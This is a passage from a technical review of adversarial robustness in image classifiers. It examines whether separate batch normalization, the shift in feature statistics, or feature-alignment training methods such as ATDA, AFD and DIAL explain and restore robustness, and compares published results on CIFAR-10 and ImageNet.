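The defense worked well in these tests, but the argument for several domains is weaker. Liu and colleagues plotted the stored statistics of 16 channels and found that they differed between branches. They also proved that, for a linear classifier, different perturbation types produce distributions with a Wasserstein distance greater than zero, but this is true of any two distributions that are not identical, however similar they are.

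On CIFAR-10 the gates also became less accurate in deeper layers, although in ordinary networks the shift grows with depth. This may be because each layer of a gated network normalizes the two domains separately, which should make them harder for later gates to tell apart.

### Separate statistics or separate affine parameters

Giving each kind of image its own batch normalization layer separates both the normalization statistics and the affine parameters (scale and offset). Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, isolated the two changes by training ResNet-50 on natural and adversarial ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy under attack fell to almost zero by the end of training when both kinds of image shared batch normalization layers, but stayed above 34% when the layers were fully separate. A third network, which computed shared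 statistics from both kinds of image but learned separate affine parameters, matched the network with fully separate layers.

They also tested group normalization and layer normalization, which compute their statistics within each image and so should have avoided the problem if mixed statistics were the cause. But with shared affine parameters, both became unstable and performed worse than separate batch normalization layers. Both matched the separate layers when given separate affine parameters.

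This contradicts Xie and Yuille's result for group normalization, and Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack. Xie and Yuille's attack had to produce one particular wrong class out of 999, while Rebuffi and colleagues' attack could produce any wrong class, which is easier. If they are right, the network with group normalization in the 2019 experiment had a weakness that the attack was too limited to reveal. The same may be true of the exceptions at small budgets, since the shared layer failed here at only 4/255.

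Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the complete comparison on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. The table gives natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at two budgets. For networks with two branches, the figures are for the adversarial branch.

| Statistics | Affine parameters | Natural, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Natural, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
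|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 0.48% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 23.14% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.86% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 23.43% |
| Separate | Shared | 85.49% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 10.64% |

At 16/255, separate affine parameters alone gave the whole benefit of separate layers, while separate statistics alone gave less than half of it. At 8/255, either change alone gave most of the benefit.

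The advantage of separate affine parameters is partly a matter of algebra. Once training ends, a batch normalization layer is just a fixed linear rule for each channel,

*z*′ = *a* · *z* + *b*, with *a* = γ/σ and *b* = β − γμ/σ.

Changing either the statistics or the affine parameters changes *a* and *b*. Separate affine parameters can therefore produce any difference between branches at test time that separate statistics can. They can also produce many others, because training can set them freely, whereas the data determine the statistics.

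The result at 8/255 still favors the original hypothesis. In the network with separate statistics and shared affine parameters, AutoAttack accuracy was practically the same with the natural statistics (42.95%) as with the adversarial ones (42.96%). Computing separate statistics for natural and adversarial images during training was enough to make the network robust with either set at test time. At 16/255, however, accuracy with the natural statistics was zero.

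Other normalization layers give mixed evidence. With shared affine parameters at 16/255, replacing batch normalization with layer normalization raised AutoAttack accuracy from 0.48% to 11.8%, and group normalization raised it to 14.5%. This suggests that mixing statistics does some harm. But instance normalization, which also computes its statistics within each image, reached only 1.2%, and a vision transformer with layer normalization reached 1.8%. Separate affine parameters raised accuracy in all four cases, to between 12.4% and 18.3%.

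Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with the statistics swapped. Its adversarial branch normalized adversarial images with statistics from natural ones, and its natural branch did the reverse. If the statistics of one domain were unsuitable for the other, the swap should have reduced robustness. At 16/255, AutoAttack accuracy was 22.40%, compared with 22.51% for the usual arrangement.

The way the shared layer fails suggests another explanation for the original puzzle. Mixed training may let a network learn to resist the particular attack it trains on while keeping high natural accuracy, without becoming robust to stronger attacks. At 16/255, the shared network kept 29.86% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack like the one used in training, close to the 31.67% of the network with separate layers, and a clear difference appeared only under AutoAttack. In Xie and Yuille's experiments,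 too, the shared network's accuracy kept falling as the attack took more steps. When they cut the training attack from 30 steps to five, the shared network dropped to about 0% under PGD-2000, but a network trained only on adversarial images lost just 3.3 points. None of these experiments directly shows why separate affine parameters would prevent this failure.

### The plotted gap in the statistics

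Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in the plot of stored means and variances, which had seemed to show the domain gap directly. The statistics of one layer depend on the affine parameters of earlier layers. If a channel's scale doubles in an earlier layer, activations that depend linearly on that channel also double, and their variance stored in a later layer quadruples, even for the same images. The plot compared natural images in the natural branch with adversarial images in the adversarial branch, so it could not separate the effect of the images from the effect of the affine parameters.

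To separate the effect of the image type from the effect of the branch, Zhang and colleagues passed natural and adversarial images through both branches. In 20 random channels of an early layer, the two kinds of image had very similar statistics when they went through the same branch, while identical images had clearly different statistics when they went through different branches. In the adversarial branch, the distance between natural and adversarial images was close to zero in every layer.

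Adversarial training makes features more stable under attack, so a small gap in the adversarial branch is unsurprising. The natural branch is more informative because its statistics also barely differed between natural and adversarial images in the plotted channels, even though it had almost no accuracy under attack.

Swapping a trained network's batch normalization statistics or affine parameters at test time leads to the same conclusion. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for several combinations.

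| Affine parameters from | Images used for statistics | Branch used for statistics | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial branch | Adversarial | Adversarial | 46.19% | 22.51% |
| Adversarial branch | Natural | Adversarial | 46.55% | 24.40% |
| Adversarial branch | Natural | Natural | 9.16% | 9.80% |
| Natural branch | Natural | Natural | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Natural branch | Adversarial | Natural | 0.00% | 0.00% |

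Robustness was almost the same whether the batch normalization statistics came from natural or adversarial images, as long as they came from a network with the same affine parameters. This also weakens the evidence from AdvProp's measure of the domain gap, which compared complete branches, and probably the evidence from the plot for gated normalization.

### Two tasks instead of two domains

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the two-domain hypothesis with a two-task hypothesis. On this view, mixed training trains the same weights for two conflicting tasks, being accurate on natural images and being robust under attack. Separate affine parameters help because they give each task some weights of its own. If so, many other kinds of separate weights should work too, even outside the normalization layers.

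Rebuffi and colleagues had already found an example in a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. They gave the model two class tokens of 768 numbers each, one for natural images and one for adversarial images, and shared everything else. Unlike the vision transformer described earlier, this model doesn't predict the class from the token, so the token can affect the prediction only through its influence on the image patches. The table compares several ways of training the model on ImageNet, with attacks at 4/255. The model with two class tokens uses the natural token in the first column and the adversarial token in the second.

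| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Both, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both, two class tokens | 83.56% | 49.87% |

Changing only 768 numbers turned a network with no robustness into a fairly robust one. Using separate affine parameters in all the normalization layers, which added about 38,000 numbers, did no better under attack (50.02%). The model with two tokens also beat ordinary training on natural images, so AdvProp's benefit doesn't depend on separate normalization either. Rebuffi and colleagues could also move smoothly between higher natural accuracy and higher robustness by averaging the two tokens in different proportions.

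Zhang and colleagues instead shared one set of batch normalization layers and trained two linear classifiers on the final features, one for natural images and one for adversarial images. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, the adversarial classifier reached 16.5% accuracy and the natural one 1.3%. Since both use the same features, the feature extractor *F* kept some information that stays useful under attack, and the natural classifier *C* did not use it well. This partly fits the feature-shift explanation, which attributes the lost robustness to *C*. The comparison is imperfect, however, because attacking each classifier produces different perturbed images and therefore different adversarial features.

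A single set of statistics and affine parameters can support robustness if training includes the right penalty. Zhang and colleagues returned to one fully shared network and penalized the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between its predictions on a natural image and on the attacked copy. This raised AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255 from 0.48% to 23.6%, slightly above the network with separate layers, but lowered natural accuracy from 93.7% to 68.9%.

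The difference between "two tasks" and "two domains" is partly one of wording. Both tasks use the same ten classes and differ only in which images the network receives. Rebuffi and colleagues still refer to natural and adversarial images as domains, though they reject the claim about statistics. The two hypotheses make different predictions only when the two-domain hypothesis specifies what differs between the domains. In Xie and Yuille's version, the channel means and variances differ, and the results at 16/255 are evidence against this. A broader version, in which some other property of the features differs, could also explain why a few separate weights help.

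### Networks trained only on natural images

The feature-shift explanation is mainly about ordinary networks, which have never trained on adversarial images. Their stored normalization statistics come entirely from natural images, so they could in principle be wrong for adversarial ones. If that were the main reason these networks fail, refitting the normalization layers to adversarial images should restore some accuracy. Xie and Yuille did this with an ordinary ImageNet network, leaving its convolutional filters unchanged, and its accuracy under PGD-2000 was 0%. By contrast, refitting the normalization layers of an adversarially trained network to natural images raised its natural accuracy from 62.3% to 73%.

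Zhang and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise in an ordinary ResNet-18 that classified 94.0% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly. Noise of size 8/255 lowered accuracy to 92.7%, and noise of size 16/255 lowered it to 86.6%. Adversarial changes of either size lowered it to zero. They also used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each kind of change moved the channel means and variances at 16/255, and found no significant difference. Because the noise moved these statistics about as far as the attack did but left accuracy at 86.6%, a shift of this size in the statistics cannot be enough to cause the failure.

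Other researchers have found that batch normalization makes ordinary networks more vulnerable. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it. Batch normalization raised natural accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under a max-norm PGD attack from 52.9% to 35.7%. Four pairs of published ImageNet networks showed the same pattern, with losses of 8.5 to 11 points in top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's five best guesses). The researchers argue that normalization discards information about the size of activations and distorts the distances between inputs, which leaves less margin around each decision.

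Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, blamed the stored statistics instead. They took networks trained on natural images and, at test time, replaced only the stored means and variances with ones computed from the attacked batch of 128 images. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.2, accuracy under BIM rose from 7.7% to 69.3%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.02, it rose from 23.1% to 46.7%, while natural accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

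These gains are large, but they depend on how the attack worked, and Awais and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the attack for the changed network. If the attacker optimized the perturbations against the stored statistics, the 69.3% accuracy was measured on examples made for a slightly different network. Taking statistics from the batch also removes any displacement that all the attacked images share, so an attacker who knew about the change could look for perturbations that do not rely on one.

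Networks that never use running averages offer a fairer test, because the attack targets the same network that is evaluated. In the same paper, CIFAR-10 networks scored 30.1% under BIM with layer normalization, 29.0% with no normalization, and 23.1% with batch normalization. Removing the stored statistics in this way gained about 6 or 7 points, far less than the 24 points gained by taking statistics from the attacked batch.

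Benz, Zhang and Kweon compared more kinds of normalization in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.25.

| Normalization | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.15% | 29.24% |
| Batch | 95.60% | 9.15% |
| Instance | 93.40% | 10.80% |
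| Layer | 90.37% | 7.24% |
| Group | 92.61% | 6.43% |

All four kinds of normalization made the network more vulnerable, although only batch normalization relies on stored statistics. Two other CIFAR-10 networks were slightly more robust with layer normalization than with batch normalization, but most robust with no normalization. Outdated statistics therefore cannot be the main cause of the added vulnerability. Benz and colleagues think that normalization makes it easier for networks to learn non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that small perturbations can change. They found that batch normalization had no effect on the robustness of networks trained only on adversarial images.

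Benz and colleagues' figures also give reason to doubt that Awais and colleagues used a strong attack. At a max-norm budget of 1/255, PGD reduced Benz and colleagues' batch-normalized ResNet-50 to 36.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Awais and colleagues' ResNet-50 still had 29.1% accuracy at a budget about five times as large. The networks and training differed, but a strong attack at that budget would normally reduce accuracy further.

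Lo and Patel (2024), in *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, later tried to correct the statistics without using the attacked batch. They used a second network, already trained on other images, to supply statistics and affine parameters to the classifier. The attacker had full access to both networks. Under five-step PGD at 8/255, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 0% to 31.5%, compared with 51.6% for adversarial training. Five-step PGD is a weak attack, and Lo and Patel report no AutoAttack result, so the defense's true robustness could be much lower.

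### What means and variances can miss

The small gap in channel statistics does not show that natural and adversarial features have the same distribution. Means and variances describe each channel separately and do not capture relations between channels. Suppose two channels are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack changes their correlation from 0.9 to −0.9. Every mean and variance stays the same, but a discriminator that labels an input natural whenever the two values have the same sign is right 86% of the time.

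Channel statistics can miss class-conditional shifts as well. When an attack swaps the features of two equally common classes, as in the earlier example, the pooled means and variances do not change, but nearly every prediction becomes wrong. Batch normalization also computes its statistics over every position in the image, so a large change in a small region may barely affect them.

Other measurements show differences that do not appear in the channel statistics. At the top of Inception v3, adversarial changes moved the features much further than random noise did, and kernel tests on late-layer features can detect a marginal shift from a few dozen images. The comparison with random noise rules out a shift in means and variances as a sufficient cause of the errors, but not a shift in how channels vary together or in how features are distributed within each class.

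## Training networks to remove the shift

Researchers test premise 4, that removing the shift restores robustness, by training a network so that its natural and adversarial features match, then checking whether accuracy under attack improves. Several groups have built training methods on this idea since 2018.

If the features of natural and adversarial inputs had the same distribution within each class, natural and adversarial error would be equal. Experiments can test whether training gets close to such a match against strong attacks, and whether aligning the features adds any robustness beyond ordinary adversarial training, which most of these methods include.

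### Matching means and covariances

Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, wanted to improve adversarial training on single-step FGSM examples, which takes little compute. Networks trained this way often resist FGSM but still fail against PGD. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full perturbation budget, so it never produces the many smaller perturbations that the budget also allows. Song and colleagues therefore treat FGSM examples as a small and unrepresentative sample of the adversarial domain, and add loss terms that align this sample with the natural images.

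Their method, ATDA, aligns the logits instead of the features at an earlier layer. For each batch, the trainer generates FGSM examples, computes the logits φ(*x*) of both sets of images, and lowers the label loss on both sets plus one-third of an alignment loss. With *k* classes, the alignment loss is the sum of three terms:

- the mean term, (1/*k*) · Σ |*m*ᵢ − *m*′ᵢ|, where *m*ᵢ and *m*′ᵢ are the average values of logit *i* on natural and adversarial images;
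- the covariance term, (1/*k*²) · Σ |*S*ᵢⱼ − *S*′ᵢⱼ|, where *S* and *S*′ are the covariance matrices of the two sets of logits;
- the margin term, which averages log(1 + exp(‖φ(*x*) − *c*_y‖₁ − ‖φ(*x*) − *c*ₙ‖₁)) over all images and all wrong classes *n*.

In the margin term, *c*_y is the center of the true class in logit space, *c*ₙ is the center of a wrong class, and the norm is the sum of absolute values. Training updates the centers using natural and adversarial images together.

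The mean and covariance terms ignore labels, so both would be zero if an attack swapped the logits of all cats with those of an equal number of dogs. The margin term would increase. For example, a cat whose logits are at a distance of 2 from the cat center and 6 from the dog center contributes 0.02 to the term, and this rises to 4.02 if the distances are reversed.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, ATDA reached 58.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.5% for single-step adversarial training and 0.5% for ordinary training. Its natural accuracy was 84.8%, slightly below the 86.2% of single-step training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy under PGD rose from 18.0% to 26.2%. When Song and colleagues tested the terms separately, the mean and covariance terms provided most of the benefit, and the margin term helped less consistently.

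### Shift and accuracy side by side

Song and colleagues also measured how much shift remained after each kind of training on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of clothing, with a budget of 0.1. They call their measure MMD, but it is the mean term from the training loss, which compares only the average logits. Unlike MMD with a Gaussian kernel, it can be zero even when the distributions are very different.

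The table combines figures for shift and accuracy. Ensemble adversarial training adds FGSM examples made against other networks to the training data. Provably robust training minimizes an upper bound on the worst loss within the perturbation budget.

| Training | Shift, FGSM | Accuracy, FGSM | Shift, PGD | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.174 | 8.3% | 5.287 | 0.1% |
| Single-step adversarial | 5.353 | 88.8% | 2.909 | 7.4% |
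| Ensemble adversarial | 5.120 | 89.0% | 1.239 | 4.3% |
| Provably robust | 0.098 | 67.4% | 0.101 | 66.8% |
| ATDA | 0.005 | 78.2% | 0.019 | 68.6% |

The PGD results mostly fit the feature-shift explanation. ATDA and provably robust training have by far the smallest shifts and are the only methods with an accuracy above 8%. The exception is ensemble training, which has less than half the shift of single-step training but is slightly less accurate.

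The FGSM results do not fit the domain-shift explanation, because single-step training more than doubled the shift relative to ordinary training yet raised accuracy from 8.3% to 88.8%. The two most accurate networks had the largest shifts and were about 10 points more accurate than ATDA, whose shift was roughly a thousand times smaller.

A difference in average logits can be harmless. If an attack added 5 to all ten logits of every image, this measure would give a shift of 5, but no prediction would change because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Dividing all of a network's logits by 100 would also make the shift 100 times smaller without changing any prediction, so the tiny values for ATDA and provably robust training may partly reflect smaller logits.

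### Attempts to repeat the gains

Other groups have had trouble reproducing ATDA's results. In *Adv-4-Adv*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) retrained it with the same kind of classifier. Its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under 20-step PGD was 16.5%, compared with 68.6% in the original paper, and only about 3 points above single-step training. On CIFAR-10 it gained half a point, compared with nearly nine originally. Zheng and colleagues suggest that differences in software library, training settings and data augmentation may explain the disagreement.

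The two groups also disagree about whether alignment helps when the training attack is already PGD. The table gives accuracy under PGD for networks trained on PGD examples, with budgets of 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.02 for SVHN and 4/255 for the other two datasets. The last column shows results for Zheng and colleagues' method, which replaces ATDA's alignment terms with discriminators.

| Dataset | Song and colleagues, no alignment | Song and colleagues, ATDA | Zheng and colleagues, no alignment | Zheng and colleagues, ATDA | Zheng and colleagues, Adv-4-Adv |
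|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.5% | 75.5% | 73.4% | 71.2% | 75.4% |
| SVHN | 19.6% | 19.6% | 51.6% | 46.3% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.0% | 60.2% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.0% | 30.9% | 30.4% | 24.1% | 29.8% |

In the original experiments, ATDA raised accuracy by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and lowered it by a point on Fashion-MNIST. The SVHN result was uninformative because neither network learned anything useful. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, ATDA never improved accuracy, and it lowered accuracy by 6 points on CIFAR-100. Their own method changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +2.0 points.

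With single-step training, by contrast, Adv-4-Adv raised accuracy under 20-step PGD over its baseline, from 13.3% to 56.2% on Fashion-MNIST and from 51.7% to 56.4% on CIFAR-10. One interpretation is that alignment stops a network from overfitting to the pattern of a weak attack. PGD training already largely prevents this, which would leave alignment little to add. PGD training may also remove most of the shift without an explicit alignment term, as the high layer-by-layer similarity in adversarially trained networks suggests. Either way, these experiments give little evidence that the remaining errors of PGD-trained networks come from a shift that alignment can remove.

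### Adversarial Feature Desensitization

Bashivan and colleagues replaced fixed statistics such as means and covariances with a trained domain discriminator. Their method, Adversarial Feature Desensitization (AFD), works on the features just before the last linear layer and follows from the error bound on adversarial domains. For each batch, the trainer generates PGD examples and makes three updates in turn:

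1. Update *F* and *C* to lower the label loss on natural images.
2. Update the discriminator *g* so that it separates natural features from adversarial ones more accurately.
3. Update *F* so that *g* mistakes adversarial features for natural ones.

The discriminator also receives each image's true label, so it compares attacked cats with natural cats instead of with all natural images. Its output is positive if it judges the features to be natural and negative if it judges them to be adversarial. The third update lowers

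log(1 + exp(−*g*(*F*(*x*′), *y*))).

If the discriminator correctly outputs −2 for an attacked image, the loss is 2.13. If *F* changes enough to raise that output to +2, the loss falls to 0.13.

AFD comes closer than ATDA to changing only the shift, because *C* never trains on attacked images. *C* can still learn to classify them, since the third update pushes the features of attacked cat images toward features that *C* already labels "cat". The labels of attacked images influence the network only through the discriminator.

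The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. TRADES, a widely used method from 2019, penalizes a network for making different predictions on an image and its attacked copy. The AFD figures are for the better of two versions, which uses the Wasserstein loss. This training objective still gives *F* a useful gradient when the discriminator is very accurate.

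| Training | Natural | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.9% | 40.1% | 36.1% |
| TRADES | 81.9% | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| AFD | 86.0% | 59.4% | 37.3% |

Under PGD, AFD is 19 points more accurate than adversarial training and 6 points more accurate than TRADES. Under AutoAttack, its lead over adversarial training shrinks to about 1 point, and it falls 6 points behind TRADES. Both attacks use the same perturbation budget, so PGD must have missed many harmful perturbations that AutoAttack found. The same pattern appears across a range of budgets. Bashivan and colleagues measured the area under each curve of accuracy against budget, on a scale from 0 to 1. AFD scored 0.56 under PGD but 0.24 under AutoAttack, while TRADES scored 0.32 under PGD and 0.25 under AutoAttack.

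Results on other datasets are similar. AFD and adversarial training differed by at most 0.3 points under AutoAttack on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

AFD raised AutoAttack accuracy from zero to 37.3% without any label loss on attacked images, which supports premise 4. But it did not remove the shift. Its error rises from 14.0% on natural images to 62.7% under AutoAttack, so by the total variation bound, the class-conditional shift under that attack is at least 48.6%. AFD's weak results do not refute premise 4, because the features still did not match.

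AFD also compressed the features. On CIFAR-10, nine directions accounted for more than 99% of their variance, while ordinary training, adversarial training and TRADES all needed more. Ten class scores have nine independent differences between them, so AFD may have removed much of the variation in directions that *C* would have ignored anyway, along with any shift in those directions.

### Estimated divergence and the error gap

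Bashivan and colleagues also used the discriminator to test whether the divergence predicts the rise in error. They took a discriminator trained on max-norm PGD at a budget of 0.031, estimated the divergence for many attacks and budgets, and plotted each estimate against the gap between adversarial and natural error. The attacks were PGD in three norms, FGSM, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and DDN, which searches for small perturbations in the Euclidean norm. The divergence and the error gap rose together, even for attacks that the network had not trained on.

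The plot doesn't include AutoAttack, which would have been the most informative test. At about the same budget, the error gap was 27 points under PGD and 49 points under AutoAttack. If the discriminator's divergence estimates were similar for the two attacks, AutoAttack would fall well off the trend. A higher estimate for AutoAttack than for PGD would strengthen the case that the divergence tracks error.

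The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, for two reasons. A larger budget moves the features further and causes more errors, so the shift and the error rate could rise together even if neither caused the other. The discriminator also receives the true labels, so it could detect successful attacks by checking whether *C*'s prediction is wrong. This partly guarantees a correlation, because a good enough discriminator would produce a larger divergence for more successful attacks even if *F* gave attacked cats the features of ordinary dogs.

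Comparing attacks that have the same budget but different success rates would address the first problem. Using a discriminator without labels would address the second, since it could detect only a shift in the marginal distribution of features.

### Matching pairs instead of distributions

TRADES compares each image with its own attacked copy and doesn't use a discriminator. Levi and colleagues write its loss as

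CE(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ · KL(*f*(*x*′) ‖ *f*(*x*)),

where CE is the usual label loss and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives a cat a 90% probability of being a cat before the attack and 60% after it. The label loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. With the common choice λ = 6, the second term contributes 1.87, so the network gains much more from making its predictions stable than from becoming more confident about the natural image.

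Matching pairs is a stricter goal than matching distributions. If the TRADES penalty is zero for every pair, the attack cannot change any prediction. However, the penalty applies only to the output, so the features can still move far in directions that *C* ignores. TRADES can therefore make a network robust without removing every shift that a feature discriminator would detect. TRADES was the most accurate method under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in Bashivan and colleagues' experiments.

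Bashivan and colleagues also tried to match the features of each pair directly by adding the average paired displacement, ‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)‖, to the label loss. On handwritten digits, this gave about 80% accuracy under attack and generalized poorly to stronger and unfamiliar attacks. AFD reached 97.7% under PGD on the same dataset. Bashivan and colleagues suggest that matching features directly may not produce the same kind of robustness as using a discriminator.

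This result doesn't show that displacement is harmless. If the displacement were zero for every attacked image, the attack would never succeed, so the penalty must have been hard to minimize or to balance against the label loss. The result also comes from a single experiment on an easy dataset.

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) identifies a difficulty with pulling paired features together. For a single linear layer with weights *W*, the natural features are *z* = *W*ᵀ*x* and the adversarial ones are

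*z*′ = *z* + *W*ᵀδ.

A penalty on the distance between *z* and *z*′ can move either one toward the other. Moving *z*′ toward *z* reduces *W*ᵀδ, the part that comes from the attack. Moving *z* toward *z*′ makes the natural features more like the corrupted ones, which can lower natural accuracy. Holding *z* fixed in the penalty avoids this second effect. AFD is similarly asymmetric, because the loss in its third update contains only adversarial features.

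### Adding a discriminator to adversarial training

Levi and colleagues' method, DIAL, adds a domain discriminator to an existing form of adversarial training. The discriminator receives no class labels and sits behind a gradient reversal layer, which passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. The training step that teaches the discriminator to separate the domains therefore also pushes *F* to make them harder to separate. The multiplier's magnitude starts small and grows during training, so the network first learns to classify.

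DIAL is useful for testing the effect of alignment because two of its versions become existing methods without the discriminator. DIAL-KL becomes TRADES, and DIAL-AWP becomes TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights. A third version, DIAL-CE, uses the ordinary label loss on natural and attacked images. The table gives results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

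| Training | Natural | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.60% | 53.08% |
| DIAL-KL | 85.25% | 58.43% | 53.75% |
| TRADES with AWP | 85.36% | 59.27% | 56.17% |
| DIAL-AWP | 85.91% | 61.10% | 56.78% |
| Adversarial training | 85.10% | 56.28% | 51.52% |
| DIAL-CE | 89.59% | 54.31% | 49.85% |

Adding the discriminator to TRADES improved accuracy by 1.8 points under PGD but only 0.7 points under AutoAttack. With weight perturbation, the gain under AutoAttack was 0.6 points. DIAL-KL beat TRADES under AutoAttack by 1.5 points on SVHN and 1.0 point on CIFAR-100. Levi and colleagues averaged three runs, with standard deviations below 0.2 points, so these gains are probably real, though small.

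DIAL-CE is less robust than adversarial training but 4.5 points more accurate on natural images. The two differ in more than the discriminator, because the adversarial training baseline uses no natural images. When Levi and colleagues removed only the discriminator from DIAL-CE, natural accuracy fell by 1.8 points and accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by 2.5 points. They ran this more controlled comparison only with PGD, and PGD overstated the discriminator's benefit for TRADES.

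### Making the discriminator aware of classes

To keep attacked cats from taking the place of natural dogs, several other groups have also given the discriminator class labels, as AFD does.

*Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds a second output to the discriminator, which predicts the class of each attacked image. The main classifier trains only on natural images. The discriminator's class output encourages the feature extractor *F* to keep the information that separates attacked cats from attacked dogs, while its domain output encourages *F* to remove the information that separates attacked images from natural ones.

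They also trained a version with only the domain output, so the network never used the labels of attacked images. It was still far more accurate under attack than an ordinary network. This would be unusually direct evidence for premise 4, since aligning unlabeled attacked images with natural ones seemed to be enough to restore accuracy.

However, the attacks in these experiments were probably too weak to support that conclusion. The full method reached 71.6% under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet-18, close to the 73.7% that the much larger top entry on RobustBench reaches under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, Hou and colleagues' method beat TRADES by just 0.1 points under PGD. They report no AutoAttack results. AFD's accuracy fell by 22 points when Bashivan and colleagues replaced PGD with AutoAttack.

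Zheng and colleagues gave each class its own discriminator in Adv-4-Adv. Using a single discriminator for all classes instead significantly lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD on all four datasets. This fits the concern about mismatched classes, although the network's label loss on attacked images should already have discouraged a complete swap. Zheng and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack either.

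In *Push Stricter to Decide Better*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2021) used one discriminator with two outputs per class, such as "natural cat" and "adversarial cat", alongside a label loss on attacked images. With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, this method reached 52.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.9% for a discriminator that distinguished only natural from adversarial inputs. Its accuracy on natural images was lower, at 86.5% compared with 89.8%.

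This comparison probably doesn't isolate the effect of class labels. The results for the simpler discriminator match those published for DIAL-CE to two decimal places under 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the row may describe DIAL itself, which differs in other ways, such as its label loss on natural images. Yin and colleagues also report an AutoAttack accuracy of only 32.4% for their adversarial training baseline, while Levi and colleagues measured 51.5% for the same method and network design at almost the same budget. Against that stronger baseline, the improvement is 0.6 points instead of nearly 20.

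### Separating the shift instead of removing it

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, did not try to make all of the features match. They split the output of a shared feature extractor into three parts using three small networks:

- robust features, which should stay the same under attack and predict the right class;
- non-robust features, which should predict the right class on natural images but the wrong one on attacked images;
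- domain-specific features, which should reveal whether the image was attacked.

A fourth network is trained to reconstruct the original features from the three parts, which discourages the other networks from discarding information. Only the robust features determine the final prediction.

On CIFAR-10, the method reached 53.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.7% for TRADES and 37.3% for AFD. A discriminator trained on the domain-specific features could still tell natural images from attacked ones, correctly identifying 99.86% of one kind and 100% of the other. The shared extractor therefore still carried a nearly complete marginal shift, yet the network was far more accurate under AutoAttack than AFD and about as accurate as DIAL-KL, two methods that try to remove such shifts. Evidently, a network can reach this level of robustness without removing the shift from everything it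 computes, as long as the final classifier doesn't depend on the features that carry the shift.

Wang and colleagues varied the training budget between 8/255 and 12/255, as well as the number and size of the attack steps, which could account for the difference of about 1 point from TRADES. The detection rates come from attacks on the classifier alone, and attacks that also targeted the discriminator might be much harder to detect.

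More recent work on alignment has focused on other mismatches. *TAROT* (2025) aims for robust features that transfer from one image dataset to another, so its domains are source and target datasets, not natural and adversarial images. *Robust Alignment* (2026) tries to reduce the conflict between natural accuracy and robustness, which it attributes to a misalignment between the input features and the network's internal representations, especially for images near a decision boundary.

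### What else the training changes

Like adversarial training, all of these methods train the network with attacked images made against it, and ATDA, DIAL-CE and Adv-4-Adv use those images' labels too. Comparing these methods with an ordinary network therefore cannot isolate the effect of alignment. The fair baseline is the same training without the alignment term. DIAL's gains of roughly 1 point over TRADES are the best available estimate of what alignment adds under AutoAttack.

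A small shift can also be a result of robustness rather than its cause. Provably robust training has no alignment term, but its shift on Fashion-MNIST was about 0.1, compared with 5.3 for ordinary training under PGD. If a network's logits change little within the perturbation budget, their averages on natural and adversarial inputs will also differ little, whether or not the network was trained to match the domains. A robust network's small shift is therefore weak evidence that the shift caused the original loss of robustness.

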